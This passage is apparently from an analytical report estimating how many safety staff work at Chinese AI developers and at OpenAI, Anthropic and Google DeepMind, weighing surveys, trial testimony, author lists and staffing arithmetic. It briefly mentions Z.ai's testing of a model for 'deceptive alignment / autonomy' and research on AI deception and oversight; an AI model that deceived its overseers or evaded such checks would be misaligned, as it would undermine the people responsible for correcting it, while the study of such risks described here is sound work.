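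That leaves 8 key groups outside universities, presumably including Shanghai AI Lab. If so, at most 7 belong to companies, and probably fewer, since other state-backed institutes may be among the 8. EconoTimes doesn't give the number of papers for any of the six developers, so its figures can't be used to rank them.

Concordia AI's definition of a key group also means that the number of groups can't substitute for a staff count. In the 2024 edition, a group qualified if at least one of its researchers had been among the last two or three authors on at least three papers. Senior researchers who guide a project usually take those positions. ByteDance's Responsible AI team, which joined Seed's new safety department in October 2026, was one of the 11 groups that qualified. The same definition could include a professor with a few students and exclude a company with 20 safety engineers and no papers.

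A single paper can also count towards two groups. *Any-Depth Alignment* lists Bo Li, who works at two American universities, and Xiaojun Xu of ByteDance as its last two authors. Under the 2024 rule, it would help both Li's group and ByteDance's to qualify.

The number of papers grew 58%, from 36 to 57, but the number of researchers may have grown much less. The same people may have written more papers each, perhaps with help from AI tools, or published work they would once have kept internal. Each figure also covers a single month, and conference deadlines can make one month much busier than another.

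The link between papers and staff is weaker still for individual companies. Z.ai reported at least 10 technical safety staff in 2026 but had no papers in the Future of Life Institute's collection. A hypothetical company with 10 safety researchers and many university partners might publish 15 papers in a year, while one with 30 safety engineers working on its own products might publish 3. Ranking the two by paper count would put the smaller team first.

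Much of the difference comes from what companies allow their staff to publish. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 2026 by nine Chinese developers, including all six covered here. Only 31 had a published safety result for that model, and only 9 had one by the day of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies may have tested them privately. Chinese rules require tests before a developer can file a model, so some people have almost certainly run safety tests whose results were not published.

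Safety staff are especially likely to be missing from author lists if their employer sees safety as a legal duty. A team that tests models for the regulator has little reason to write papers, and the company may not want attackers to know how its filters work.

Differences in publication policy distort comparisons between companies. Suppose two developers each have 30 safety staff. One encourages publication, and 24 of its staff appear on papers, while the other restricts it and only 6 do. An analyst comparing the author lists would conclude that the first company had four times as many safety staff. Capture-recapture wouldn't correct this, because people whose employer forbids them to publish can't be in any sample.

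Where a company has disclosed its safety headcount, the analyst can estimate what share of its safety staff publish. If a developer reports 20 safety staff and the analyst finds 8 of them in author lists, the share is 40%. If the analyst finds 12 names at another developer, the same share gives an estimate of 30 safety staff. This is reasonable only if the two companies have similar publication policies and the two counts use the same definition. If the second company actually lets 80% of its safety staff publish, it has 15 safety staff.

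## How the figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were made

To judge whether a Chinese safety team is small, people usually compare it with those at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Those companies don't publish safety headcounts either, and none of them gave one to the Future of Life Institute. Most available figures come from outsiders, who used methods much like those used for Chinese developers. Recent figures for OpenAI alone range from 15 people to about 200.

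### McAleese's survey of the field

The lowest figures come from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists organisations around the world that work on AI safety and estimates the staff of each. McAleese arrived at about 600 FTEs in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. These are the entries for the three companies:

| Company | Technical safety FTEs | Governance FTEs |
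|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |

The three companies therefore had 85 technical FTEs, about 14% of the total for organisations still active in 2025.

McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made "an intuitive guess". For the big companies, McAleese also used research agendas, such as Google DeepMind's, to estimate how many people the work would occupy. The lab figures cover teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, so they are closest to a narrow count. They probably miss the same people as author lists do.

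Several readers thought the lab figures were too low. One was surprised by how few people the table listed for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another believed, without giving a source, that Google DeepMind's safety team had grown to more than 40, at least a third above McAleese's figure. McAleese agreed that the figures could be underestimates because both companies had been growing rapidly. Many of their employees might also work on safety some of the time, which would add FTEs that a count of full-time teams leaves out.

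A third reader argued more generally that if each edition finds people the previous one missed, the latest total is probably also too low, perhaps by 50 to 100%. McAleese had estimated in the 2022 edition that fewer than 50 people did technical safety research in 2016, but the new edition's figure for that year was above 100.

McAleese replied that the new edition included more organisations and used a different model. In the old model, an organisation started with one person and grew steadily. In the new one, it has its current number of staff in every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010 as well as in 2025. That change raises the estimates for past years but doesn't show that the present estimate leaves anyone out, so a correction of 50 to 100% is probably too large. Applying such a correction to Anthropic or Google DeepMind would also be wrong,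 since McAleese had already included both. The remark about 40 people at Google DeepMind is more relevant to the dispute, even without a source.

Individual entries can be too high as well. McAleese listed the China AI Safety and Development Association with 10 FTEs in 2025, although AI Frontiers reported that the association had no dedicated staff that year.

The technical table includes no Chinese AI developers. Its only Chinese entry is a research group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. ByteDance already had a Responsible AI team at the time, so the absence of Chinese companies reflects which organizations McAleese listed, not how many safety staff they had.

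### Olson's count of four companies

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, produced a much higher total in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), which she called "a rough estimate". According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

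The column is behind a paywall. Mentat's summary describes the counting method as undisclosed but also notes that the figures are paywalled, so the column may explain more than the summary suggests. The summary also mentions about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but it is unclear whether Olson counted them or the figures came from other reports.

This matters when working out the other companies' figures by subtraction. If Olson's 373 includes the 200 at OpenAI and three at xAI, 170 people remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. If Olson counted 120 at OpenAI instead, 250 remain. The full column is a better source for single companies' figures.

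The definition is also uncertain, because Olson's phrase "safety-oriented roles" could fit any of the three counts. The total of 373 is more than four times McAleese's 85 for nearly the same companies, so it probably includes many people who work on current products. But the total for four companies of this size would probably be far higher if Olson had included all their content reviewers and security engineers. The middle count is therefore the best guess, though an uncertain one.

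### Testimony about OpenAI

The most direct figure for any of the three companies comes from Zico Kolter's 2026 testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*. He chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a four-person panel that can stop the company from releasing a model (Fortune, 2025).

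Kolter also described the groups that do this work, which makes it possible to compare the figure with the three counts:

| Group at OpenAI | Work | Included in |
|---|---|---|
| Safety systems | Guardrails and evaluations | Middle |
| Preparedness | The company's framework for dangerous capabilities | Narrow |
| Alignment | Training models to "align with human values" | Narrow or middle |
| Model policy | The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave | Broad |
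| Investigations | Probably misuse of the models | Probably broad |

The figure of 200 is therefore a middle count plus some policy staff and investigators. It isn't a full broad count, because the list doesn't include cybersecurity or legal compliance staff. Kolter didn't give the size of each group, so the narrow count could be, for example, 30 or 100.

A committee chair has much better access to staffing information than an outsider, and a witness who gives a false number under oath takes a serious risk. But OpenAI's commitment to safety was in dispute at the trial, so anyone defending the company had a reason to include borderline teams. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, and Piedmont Exedra reported that she was one of three witnesses that day who suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission. "About 200" is also a round number,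 and it may or may not include contractors.

The 200 in Mentat's summary may not independently confirm the other number, because both could come from the same statement by OpenAI.

### How OpenAI can have both 15 and 200

Kolter's figure is about 13 times McAleese's, but the two could both be roughly right. They differ in date, in method and in definition.

The date explains little, because McAleese found that technical safety FTEs in the whole field grew by about 21% a year. At that rate, OpenAI's 15 would have become 18 a year later.

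The method could explain more of the difference. In an invented example, only half of OpenAI's full-time safety researchers appear in the research agendas and profiles, so the true number is 30 in 2025 and about 36 by 2026. The other 164 people in Kolter's figure work on guardrails, routine evaluations, policy or investigations. The method then accounts for a factor of 2, the date for 1.2 and the definition for about 5.6.

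Some evidence supports the low narrow count. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can), but that only about 16 remained by August. This is close to McAleese's 15 for the following year. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI for about two years and knew the field, but he had been gone for four months and was openly critical of the company's direction. McAleese may also have seen the interview. Even so, the similar figures suggest that the different definitions explain most of the gap between 15 and 200.

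| Source | Company | Safety staff | Date | Basis | Closest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI | About 16 | August 2024 | Former employee's knowledge | Narrow |
| McAleese | OpenAI | 15 FTEs | 2025 | Public profiles and research | Narrow |
| McAleese | Google DeepMind | 30 FTEs | 2025 | Public profiles and research | Narrow |
| McAleese | Anthropic | 40 FTEs | 2025 | Public profiles and research | Narrow |
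| Olson | Four companies together | About 373 | March 2026 | Unclear | Probably middle |
| Kolter | OpenAI | About 200 | 2026 | Testimony | Middle, plus some broad |

McAleese's definition is the only one that covers all three companies separately, and by that definition Anthropic has the most safety staff and OpenAI the fewest. Comparing the newest figure for each company (200 for OpenAI, 40 for Anthropic and 30 for Google DeepMind) is misleading because these figures don't share a definition. It makes OpenAI appear to have five times as many safety staff as Anthropic.

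Other evidence fills few of the gaps. Briefly's *The nine people trying to stop AI from ruining the world* profiles one small group at Anthropic, and readers could mistake the nine in its headline for the company's total. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures the share of each company's published research that concerns safety. It used an index of papers for Google DeepMind but website posts for OpenAI and Anthropic, and those two companies seemed to have different standards for what to publish. Its author thought that only Google DeepMind's share was a reasonable guide to how researchers divided their time, and none of the three shares gives a number of people.

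### When teams disappear but their staff remain

OpenAI reorganised its safety work several times in 2026, so a list of its teams can be out of date within months.

In one of these changes, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which had seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone, not to research misaligned models, so an analyst who relied on the word "alignment" would have wrongly included its seven members in the narrow count. A spokesperson said that six or seven staff were reassigned to similar work but couldn't say which teams they had joined, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. If that is right, the change removed no safety staff but made the team's former members much harder for outsiders to find.

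The change to the Preparedness team was larger. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for these areas, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

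The headcount depends less on whether OpenAI "disbanded" the Preparedness team than on what its members do now, which a headline about the team's end doesn't show. If, for example, 20 of the 200 safety staff had been in Preparedness, an analyst who added up the named safety teams after the change would count 180, while one who counted people by main duty would still count 200. If 10 of the 20 began to spend 40% of their time on ordinary product work and everyone else worked on safety full time, the total would be 196 FTEs.

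Departures of well-known people can mislead in a similar way. Johannes Heidecke, whom OpenAI had named in its survey answer as the leader of Safety Systems, left in July, when the company moved safety back into research. TNW also reported that Chloé Bakalar, the ethics lead, and Josh Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team, had left. Even if all three were among Kolter's 200, they made up only 1.5% of the total, though their departures may be a serious loss of experience and influence.

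Kolter's testimony listed Preparedness as a separate team, so the figure of 200 probably describes OpenAI before these summer changes. An estimate for December 2026 could start from 200 but should have a wide range, because the company may have since hired more safety staff or moved some of them to other work.

### Safety work outside the safety teams

Safety staff who work in general research teams are as hard to count as those in Qwen's post-training team. Small contributions from many people can also add up. If 300 researchers each spent 5% of their time on safety, that would amount to 15 FTEs, as many as McAleese's technical figure for OpenAI.

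Google DeepMind's figure is further complicated because the lab belongs to Google, whose own security, policy and content staff also protect products built on DeepMind's models. As with Alibaba and Qwen, those people belong in a broad count for the group but not in one for the model lab alone.

Outside evaluators do some of the work that a company might otherwise give to its own staff. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in summer 2026, partly because it worked with a range of external testers, none of whom are on its payroll. McAleese's survey lists 31 technical FTEs at METR, 19 at Apollo Research and 50 at Britain's AI Security Institute, all outside evaluators. Together they have 100, more than the 85 at the three companies.

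Adding those 100 to any developer's headcount would be wrong, because evaluators work with several companies and also do their own research. But leaving them out can distort a comparison. A developer that hired 10 people to run tests it had previously left to outsiders would raise its headcount by 10, even if the tests stayed the same. The clearest solution is to list outside evaluators separately, with the number of people and the time they spent on each developer's models where these are known.

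### The effect of total staff

The share of employees who work on safety can change without anyone joining or leaving a safety team. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI to Double Workforce to 8,000 by End of 2026* (2026). A safety staff of 200 would be 4.4% of 4,500 employees but 2.5% of 8,000. OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff to keep the share at 4.4%.

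Growth in sales staff has the same effect. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings in about a year. Dividing by the number of technical staff would avoid this problem, but outsiders rarely know it.

The available figures for Anthropic also come from different years. *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (Olson, 2026) gave that total in February. McAleese's figure of 40 would be 2% of it, but dates from 2025, when the company was probably smaller. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned sale of shares, may give a better total. American rules require such a filing to give the number of employees if that is material to the business, but not the number who work on safety.

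## Combining the evidence and comparing companies

No single method gives a reliable safety headcount for any of the six Chinese developers. An analyst may have a survey answer, a news report, three job adverts and a list of authors for one company, and must combine them into one estimate before comparing it with other companies' estimates. Most mistakes at this stage come from mixing definitions or dates, or from counting one statement twice.

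### A procedure for one company

1. List every item of evidence with the company unit it describes, and place it under the narrow, middle or broad count. Drop items that fit none of them, such as the size of a data department.
2. Convert each number to the same date.
3. Mark each number as a floor, a ceiling (a number that the true headcount does not exceed) or a point estimate (a best guess that may be too high or too low).
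4. Trace each item to its origin, and keep only one item per origin.
5. Combine what remains into a range with a best guess and a confidence level, and state which numbers are assumptions.

How to adjust an estimate to another date depends on the type of number. A point estimate can grow at the company's likely rate, so an estimate of 20 people becomes about 23 after half a year at 30% a year (20 × 1.3^0.5). A floor should stay the same or fall, because the company may have hired nobody and some people may have left. A ceiling should rise to allow for possible hiring. Using growth rates for the whole field is risky, since one company's safety staff can shrink while the field grows, as OpenAI's did in 2024 by Kokotajlo's account.

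Repeated estimates are easy to miss when each writer adds a little. In March 2026 Olson wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat and Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) both repeated this and added news of OpenAI's hiring plans. The three pages therefore contain only one count of staff. An analyst who treated them as three independent estimates of equal quality would wrongly shrink the margin of error by about 42% (1 − 1/√3).

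An 80% range is a useful standard for the last step. If the analyst made many such estimates, the true number should fall inside the range about four times in five.

A weighted average can combine two independent point estimates, with more weight on the more precise one. The average works better on logarithms because errors in headcounts tend to be multiples ("twice too high") rather than fixed amounts. Suppose the estimate from job adverts is 28 people, give or take a factor of 3.5, and the estimate from author lists is 14, give or take a factor of 2. Each weight is proportional to 1/(ln f)², where f is the factor, so the adverts get 23% of the weight and the author lists 77%. The combined estimate is 28^0.23 × 14^0.77, or about 16, with a range of 9 to 30.

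Averaging two estimates works only if they measure the same thing and don't share a flaw. Job adverts and author lists both miss an engineer who moved in from another team and never publishes, so an average of the two will miss that engineer too. If the two ranges barely overlap, the most likely reason is that they use different definitions, and averaging a narrow count with a broad one gives a number that fits neither definition.

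### Z.ai: a disclosed floor

Z.ai is the easiest of the six because it has given numbers.

| Item | Count | Date | Type | Observed or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10+" technical staff in the Safety Center | Middle | Spring 2026 | Floor | Observed |
| "20~30" technical staff in three teams | Middle, perhaps with some other staff | November 2025 | Weak ceiling | Observed |
| Test for deceptive alignment or autonomy | Narrow work, but no number | Spring 2026 | | Observed |
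| Round-the-clock duty roster | Unclear | Spring 2026 | | Observed |
| 20% of staff leave each year | Middle | | | Assumed |
| Team grows by at most 30% a year | Middle | | | Assumed |

In its latest answers to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai said that before releasing its current model it had trained a version to excel at potentially dangerous tasks, and gave "Deceptive alignment / Autonomy" as the area. So someone at Z.ai did work that the narrow count covers. But one engineer could have done it in a few weeks between other jobs, so we can't use it to estimate how many people at Z.ai do this work.

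Z.ai's duty roster provides a check on the lower bound for its safety staff. The company told the institute that it had an emergency plan for AI safety incidents, with a named incident commander and people on duty at all hours. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and about five allowing for holidays. That is consistent with a team of ten or more, but it doesn't raise the lower bound, because the people on the roster may be Safety Center engineers already counted, or operations staff who answer the phone from home.

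The index's remark that Z.ai has a dedicated safety team probably rests on the same survey answer, so it drops out as a repeat.

For 1 December 2026, the estimate for Z.ai under the middle count is 9 to 40 people, with roughly 80% confidence, and most likely about 18. The low end is the floor of 10, reduced to about 9 in case a few people left and nobody replaced them. The high end is the ceiling of 30, which is almost 13 months old, raised to about 40 at the assumed growth rate. The best guess is about 18 because the Safety Center probably had between 10 and 20 people in spring and Z.ai may have a few specialists elsewhere. If the true number is outside the range, it is more likely to be above it than below, since Z.ai could have hired faster than assumed or left a team out of its answer.

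### ByteDance Seed: a named department of unknown size

The only number ByteDance has given for Seed's new department is the 10 posts it advertised. Press reports about who moved into the department, read literally, suggest at least five people: its head, at least two from the Responsible AI "team" and at least two "members" of Chat.

Anything above five needs assumptions about each part of the department.

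| Part of the department | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former Responsible AI team | 8 | 20 | 50 |
| Staff from Chat | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| New researchers at work by 1 December | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 33 | 86 |

All the figures in the table are assumed. The high figure for Responsible AI is about the size of Doubao's Session team. The low figure is about the size of the smallest team that could have published enough to get onto Concordia AI's list of key research groups while also working on ByteDance's own models.

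Adding up the low column exaggerates the uncertainty, because all three parts are unlikely to be small at once. If each row is an 80% range and the parts vary independently, the 80% range for the sum is about 18 to 75. But the row ranges are guesses, so it is better to widen the result to 15 to 80 and lower the confidence to 70%, with a best guess of about 35.

The department's duties make the lower end plausible, since three people on each of the five would make 15.

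Seed's middle count may also be slightly larger than the department, because ByteDance advertised its *Model Safety Analyst* job under "Seed Global Data". That team may no longer belong to Seed, so the estimate leaves it out.

The size of the old Responsible AI team matters most. If a former member said it had 20 people, the simple range from the table would shrink from 11–86 to 23–56.

### DeepSeek: no staffing disclosure

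DeepSeek had about 300 employees in mid-2026, according to The Strategist's figures. In January 2024, it credited seven people with compliance work. Neither number supports a narrow or middle count, so the cells for those counts should stay empty.

Filling a gap in one company's data with another company's safety share gives a guess about Chinese developers in general. If Z.ai's safety staff made up 1% to 4% of its employees, the same share of DeepSeek's 300 employees would be 3 to 12 people, but the only information about DeepSeek in that estimate is its size. Using the estimate to compare the two companies' safety shares would also be circular, because it assumes the shares are equal.

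The broad count has slightly more support. If DeepSeek's seven compliance staff handled model filings, and a fifth of them left each year without being replaced, about four would remain in December 2026. DeepSeek would much more likely replace them, since the law still requires the filings. "At least 4, if the compliance staff work on models" is a defensible entry, but it is too weak to use in comparisons.

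One good lead could fill the middle cell, such as a named team, a job advert with safety as its main duty, or two or three people who appear on several DeepSeek safety papers.

### Nine developers in one table

The table gives each developer's best available figure. Only rows with the same count can be compared directly.

| Developer | Count | Safety staff | Total staff | Date of safety figure | Source quality |
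|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Middle | 9 to 40 | | December 2026 | Fair: company's own floor, assumed upper end |
| ByteDance Seed | Middle | 15 to 80 | | December 2026 | Weak: department confirmed, size assumed |
| DeepSeek | | | About 300, mid-2026 | | None for safety staff |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | | | | | None: two safety layers known, neither with a size |
| Moonshot | | | | | None |
| MiniMax | | | | | None |
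| OpenAI | Middle, plus some broad | About 200 | About 4,500, March 2026 | 2026 | Good: testimony, but a round number |
| Anthropic | Narrow | 40 FTEs | About 5,300, September 2026 | 2025 | Weak: outsider's estimate |
| Google DeepMind | Narrow | 30 FTEs | | 2025 | Weak: outsider's estimate |

Qwen's cell is empty because the 43 names on the *Qwen3Guard* paper can't be turned into a headcount. The exchange filings of Z.ai and MiniMax should provide the missing figures for their total staff.

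Dividing the safety headcount in a company's row by its total headcount can be misleading if the two counts come from different dates. Anthropic had about 2,000 employees in February 2026 and 5,300 in September. McAleese's figure of 40 safety staff is 2% of the first total and 0.8% of the second, but nobody recounted the safety staff between those months.

### Absolute numbers

Under the middle count, OpenAI has between almost 4 and about 22 times as many safety staff as Z.ai. The lower figure assumes that policy staff and investigators make up a quarter of Kolter's 200, and compares the remaining 150 with Z.ai's upper estimate of 40. The higher figure compares all 200 with Z.ai's lower estimate of 9. To match OpenAI, Z.ai would need almost 4 times as many safety staff as its upper estimate, which seems very unlikely for a company that described its team as "10+" in spring.

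The gap between OpenAI and Seed is less certain. OpenAI could have 13 times as many safety staff as Seed (200 and 15) or less than twice as many (150 and 80). If Responsible AI turned out to have had 100 people, the gap might be negligible.

There is no separate middle count for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Subtracting OpenAI and xAI from Olson's total suggests something like 170 to 250 people for the two together. An even split would give each company at least 85, well above Z.ai's range, but a split of 140 and 30 is also possible, and 30 is within that range.

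At least one Chinese developer, Z.ai, appears to employ more people on safety than a US competitor, xAI. The low estimate for Z.ai is 10 people, which is higher than any published figure for xAI. xAI reported four in 2025, and Mentat estimated two or three in 2026. This is one of the better-supported comparisons because it relies only on the low end of Z.ai's range. It would be wrong if xAI had since hired a safety team without announcing it, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of one.

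### Shares of staff

A small company can have far fewer safety staff than a large one but trail it much less in the share of employees who work on safety. To show this for Z.ai, the table below assumes that the company has 900 employees. Readers can replace this figure with the total from its latest filing, and the shares calculated for Z.ai will change in inverse proportion.

| Safety staff at Z.ai | Share of 900 | OpenAI's lead in numbers | OpenAI's lead in share, with 4,500 staff | OpenAI's lead in share, with 8,000 staff |
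|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the spring floor) | 1.1% | 20 times | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| 18 (best guess for December) | 2.0% | 11 times | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 40 (upper end for December) | 4.4% | 5 times | None | Z.ai leads |

If Z.ai's safety staff is at the lower bound, OpenAI has 20 times as many safety staff and 5 times as many employees, so the share of its employees working on safety is 4 times as high. At Z.ai's upper end, the shares are equal. The last column assumes that OpenAI reached its planned 8,000 employees without adding to its 200 safety staff. Its share would then be 2.5%, close to the best guess for Z.ai.

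Every row of the table supports the claim that OpenAI has many more safety staff than Z.ai. The claim that OpenAI devotes a larger share of its staff to safety is likely true for spring 2026 but uncertain for December.

The often-quoted average of 3.4% safety staff at four Western companies is a poor benchmark for a company like Z.ai. Mentat objects that averaging such different companies makes the ones with few safety staff look better than they are. If 200 of the 373 safety staff counted work at OpenAI, the other three companies have 173 among more than 6,500 employees, or less than 2.7%.

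A company's safety share also depends on which other staff it employs directly. Wu and colleagues note that Seed and Qwen may leave decisions about sales and marketing to their parent groups, while Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax make their own. Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on customers' own infrastructure, a business that needs many people for sales and installation. Only one of DeepSeek's 47 job postings was for sales. Two developers with the same number of researchers and safety staff could therefore have quite different safety shares. If 300 of Z.ai's assumed 900 employees worked in sales, installation and administration, the floor for its safety share would be 1.1% of all staff but 1.7% of technical staff. The second figure is fairer to compare with Seed's, but ByteDance has not published the numbers needed for that comparison.

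### The same comparison under the narrow count

For the narrow count, the Western column has McAleese's figures, from 15 to 40 FTEs per company, and the Chinese column has none.

The Western figures are small enough that the apparent gap could disappear. If Seed's department had 35 people and 15 of them mainly studied deception, oversight or dangerous capabilities, Seed would match McAleese's figure for OpenAI. Matching that figure wouldn't show that the companies are equal, because it is old and probably too low. If OpenAI had 60 such researchers in 2026, it would still have four times as many as Seed. On the available evidence, the gap in these researchers could be anywhere from zero to very large.

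Shares are even more sensitive to small changes in headcount. OpenAI's 15 would be 0.33% of 4,500 employees. One full-time alignment researcher at DeepSeek, which has about 300 employees, would also be 0.33%, and a second would make DeepSeek's share twice OpenAI's. A ranking by share isn't worth publishing because one new employee could change the order.

Comments that researchers at Moonshot and other labs made to foreign visitors in spring give some reason to expect a real gap in absolute numbers. But they made these comments before Seed announced its department, and the attitudes they expressed can't be converted into a headcount.

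### The broad count and the large groups

Counting moderation, compliance and security staff can reverse the comparison, because Alibaba and ByteDance belong to groups that employ such staff for many other businesses. No usable total exists for either group, so the following example uses invented numbers.

A group has 100,000 employees, including 5,000 content reviewers and security engineers. Its model lab has 35 safety staff. A stand-alone American developer has 4,500 employees and, by a broad count, 350 safety staff. How the two compare depends on how many of the group's 5,000 reviewers and engineers work on AI models or products.

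| Share of the 5,000 who work on AI | Group's broad count | Share of the group's staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85 | 0.09% |
| 10% | 535 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 5,035 | 5.0% |

The group overtakes the American developer in safety headcount once about 6.3% of the 5,000 work on AI (315/5,000). Its share of staff working on safety stays lower even if all of them do, because the American developer's share is 7.8% (350/4,500). An advocate for either company could therefore choose an accurate figure that favors it.

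The last row is wrong under the definition used here because it counts people who review shopping listings or short videos. It is also the easiest to fill in from public information, because a company is more likely to publish the size of its whole security department than the number of people in it who work on AI.

Google is a fairer match than OpenAI for a group like ByteDance. Comparing all of ByteDance with Google DeepMind alone would count content moderators only on the Chinese side.

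Contractors cause the same kind of error in the other direction. From 2021 to 2022, 51 data annotators in Nairobi worked on ChatGPT, including on graphic and violent material. A contractor, Sama, employed them, so OpenAI's headcount would not include them. If a Chinese group employs its reviewers directly and an American company hires them through a contractor, comparing payrolls will show a gap even if both companies do the same amount of reviewing.

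The gap that remains under the middle count may therefore not remain under the broad one. The gap between Z.ai and OpenAI probably does, since Z.ai has no parent group with thousands of reviewers to draw on. For ByteDance or Alibaba, even the direction of the gap is unknown.

### What a missing team or a large security department implies

A company without a visible safety team may still have safety staff. Z.ai declined to answer in summer 2025 but reported "20~30" people in its next answer, so an analyst who had entered zero after the first response would probably have been wrong.

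Failing to find a named safety team is weak evidence that a developer has no safety staff. Suppose that 7 of 10 developers have at least five safety staff in the middle count, and that outsiders can find a named team at only 40% of those seven. On average, 4.2 of the seven would have no visible team, and neither would the other three developers. So of the 7.2 developers with no visible team, 4.2, or 58%, would still have at least five safety staff. Failing to find a team lowers the chance only from 70% to 58%, which is too small a drop to justify recording zero.

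Failing to find a safety team is stronger evidence that none exists where companies usually disclose their teams. If outsiders could find 90% of teams, the same calculation would put the chance that a company with no visible team has one at 0.7 out of 3.7, or 19%. Finding no team is therefore stronger evidence at xAI than at Moonshot or MiniMax. xAI had answered the question a year earlier and competes with companies that name their teams, whereas the institute never asked Moonshot or MiniMax.

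A large group's security department doesn't show that its model safety work is well staffed, though people sometimes assume it does. An online retailer needs people to stop fraud, and a video platform needs people to review videos, whether or not anyone tests the group's language models. If such a department is about equally likely in both cases, an analyst learns almost nothing about the middle count from seeing one. Alibaba's security team probably does include people who work on models, since the Future of Life Institute counts it as one of the company's two safety layers, but there could be 5 of them or 500.

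### Which comparisons the evidence permits

Under the middle count, the evidence supports a firm comparison of safety staff numbers for only two pairs of companies. OpenAI has more safety staff than Z.ai, and Z.ai has more than xAI.

The six Chinese developers can't be ranked, because four of them have no figure. The ranges for the other two, Seed and Z.ai, overlap. Taken at face value, those ranges give about a three in four chance that Seed has the larger team. A writer can therefore call Seed's team "probably larger", provided they add that Seed's range is based almost entirely on assumptions.

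Claims about whole countries need even more care. Olson's total for four Western companies is 373 safety staff. The best guesses for Z.ai and Seed add up to 53, so for the six Chinese developers to match that total, the other four would need 320 between them, or an average of 80 each. That average is more than twice the best guess for Seed, which has the most visible safety department of the six. If Olson's total is a middle count, the six together therefore probably employ fewer people on safety than the four Western companies do. Large safety teams inside Alibaba could change this result, and nothing published so far rules them out.

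## What headcount says about safety effort

A developer with more safety staff can usually do more safety work, but its models aren't necessarily safer. The staff may lack the computing power to run their experiments, or managers may ignore what they find. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document for AI developers, treats qualified evaluation teams, adequate evaluation resources and the assignment of responsibilities as separate items. The behavior of the finished models is a fourth item to consider separately.

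The amount of testing each model gets also depends on how many models the company releases. A team of 12 testers can give each model three person-years of testing if the company releases four a year, but only one if it releases 12.

### Computing power

Safety researchers need chips to train experimental models, run automated attacks and study what happens inside large models. Seed promised computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams but did not specify a number of chips. According to AsiaOne, Seed also promised a long-term investment in safety.

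The promise of chips "on a par" with those of Seed's model teams could refer to chips per researcher or to the total. Suppose the model teams had 1,000 researchers and 50,000 chips, or 50 chips per researcher. A safety department of 35 people would need 1,750 chips to match them per researcher, which is 3.5% of what the model teams have, and 50,000 to match their total.

OpenAI's experience is a reason to check whether safety teams receive the resources they are promised. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that share.

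The best check on Seed's promise would be the share of its chip-hours that the department used over a year. Failing that, former employees could say whether managers approved their requests for chips. Safety papers with large experiments on Seed's own best models would also help, since these require a lot of computing power and access to the models.

### Authority over releases

郑嘉意 of Wallstreetcn pointed out that ByteDance has not disclosed whether Seed's new department takes part in release reviews, can demand more tests, or can pause a feature. The reporter wanted ByteDance to disclose which models and products its safety evaluations cover, how outside testing fits into the release process, and how a dangerous finding affects the decision to launch.

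The reporting line lets the department's head take concerns straight to the head of Seed. But people use Seed's models through the chatbot Doubao, the coding tool TRAE and ByteDance's cloud service. The Doubao product group is outside Seed, so stopping a Doubao feature may need someone else's agreement. ByteDance's separate data and 安全 department could also have a say.

Authority is unclear at Western companies as well. The Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI for letting leadership override its Safety Advisory Group. The Institute also could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives.

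A few people with a veto can matter more than a large team that only gives advice. The four members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, but adding them to the company's roughly 200 safety staff would raise the headcount by only 2%.

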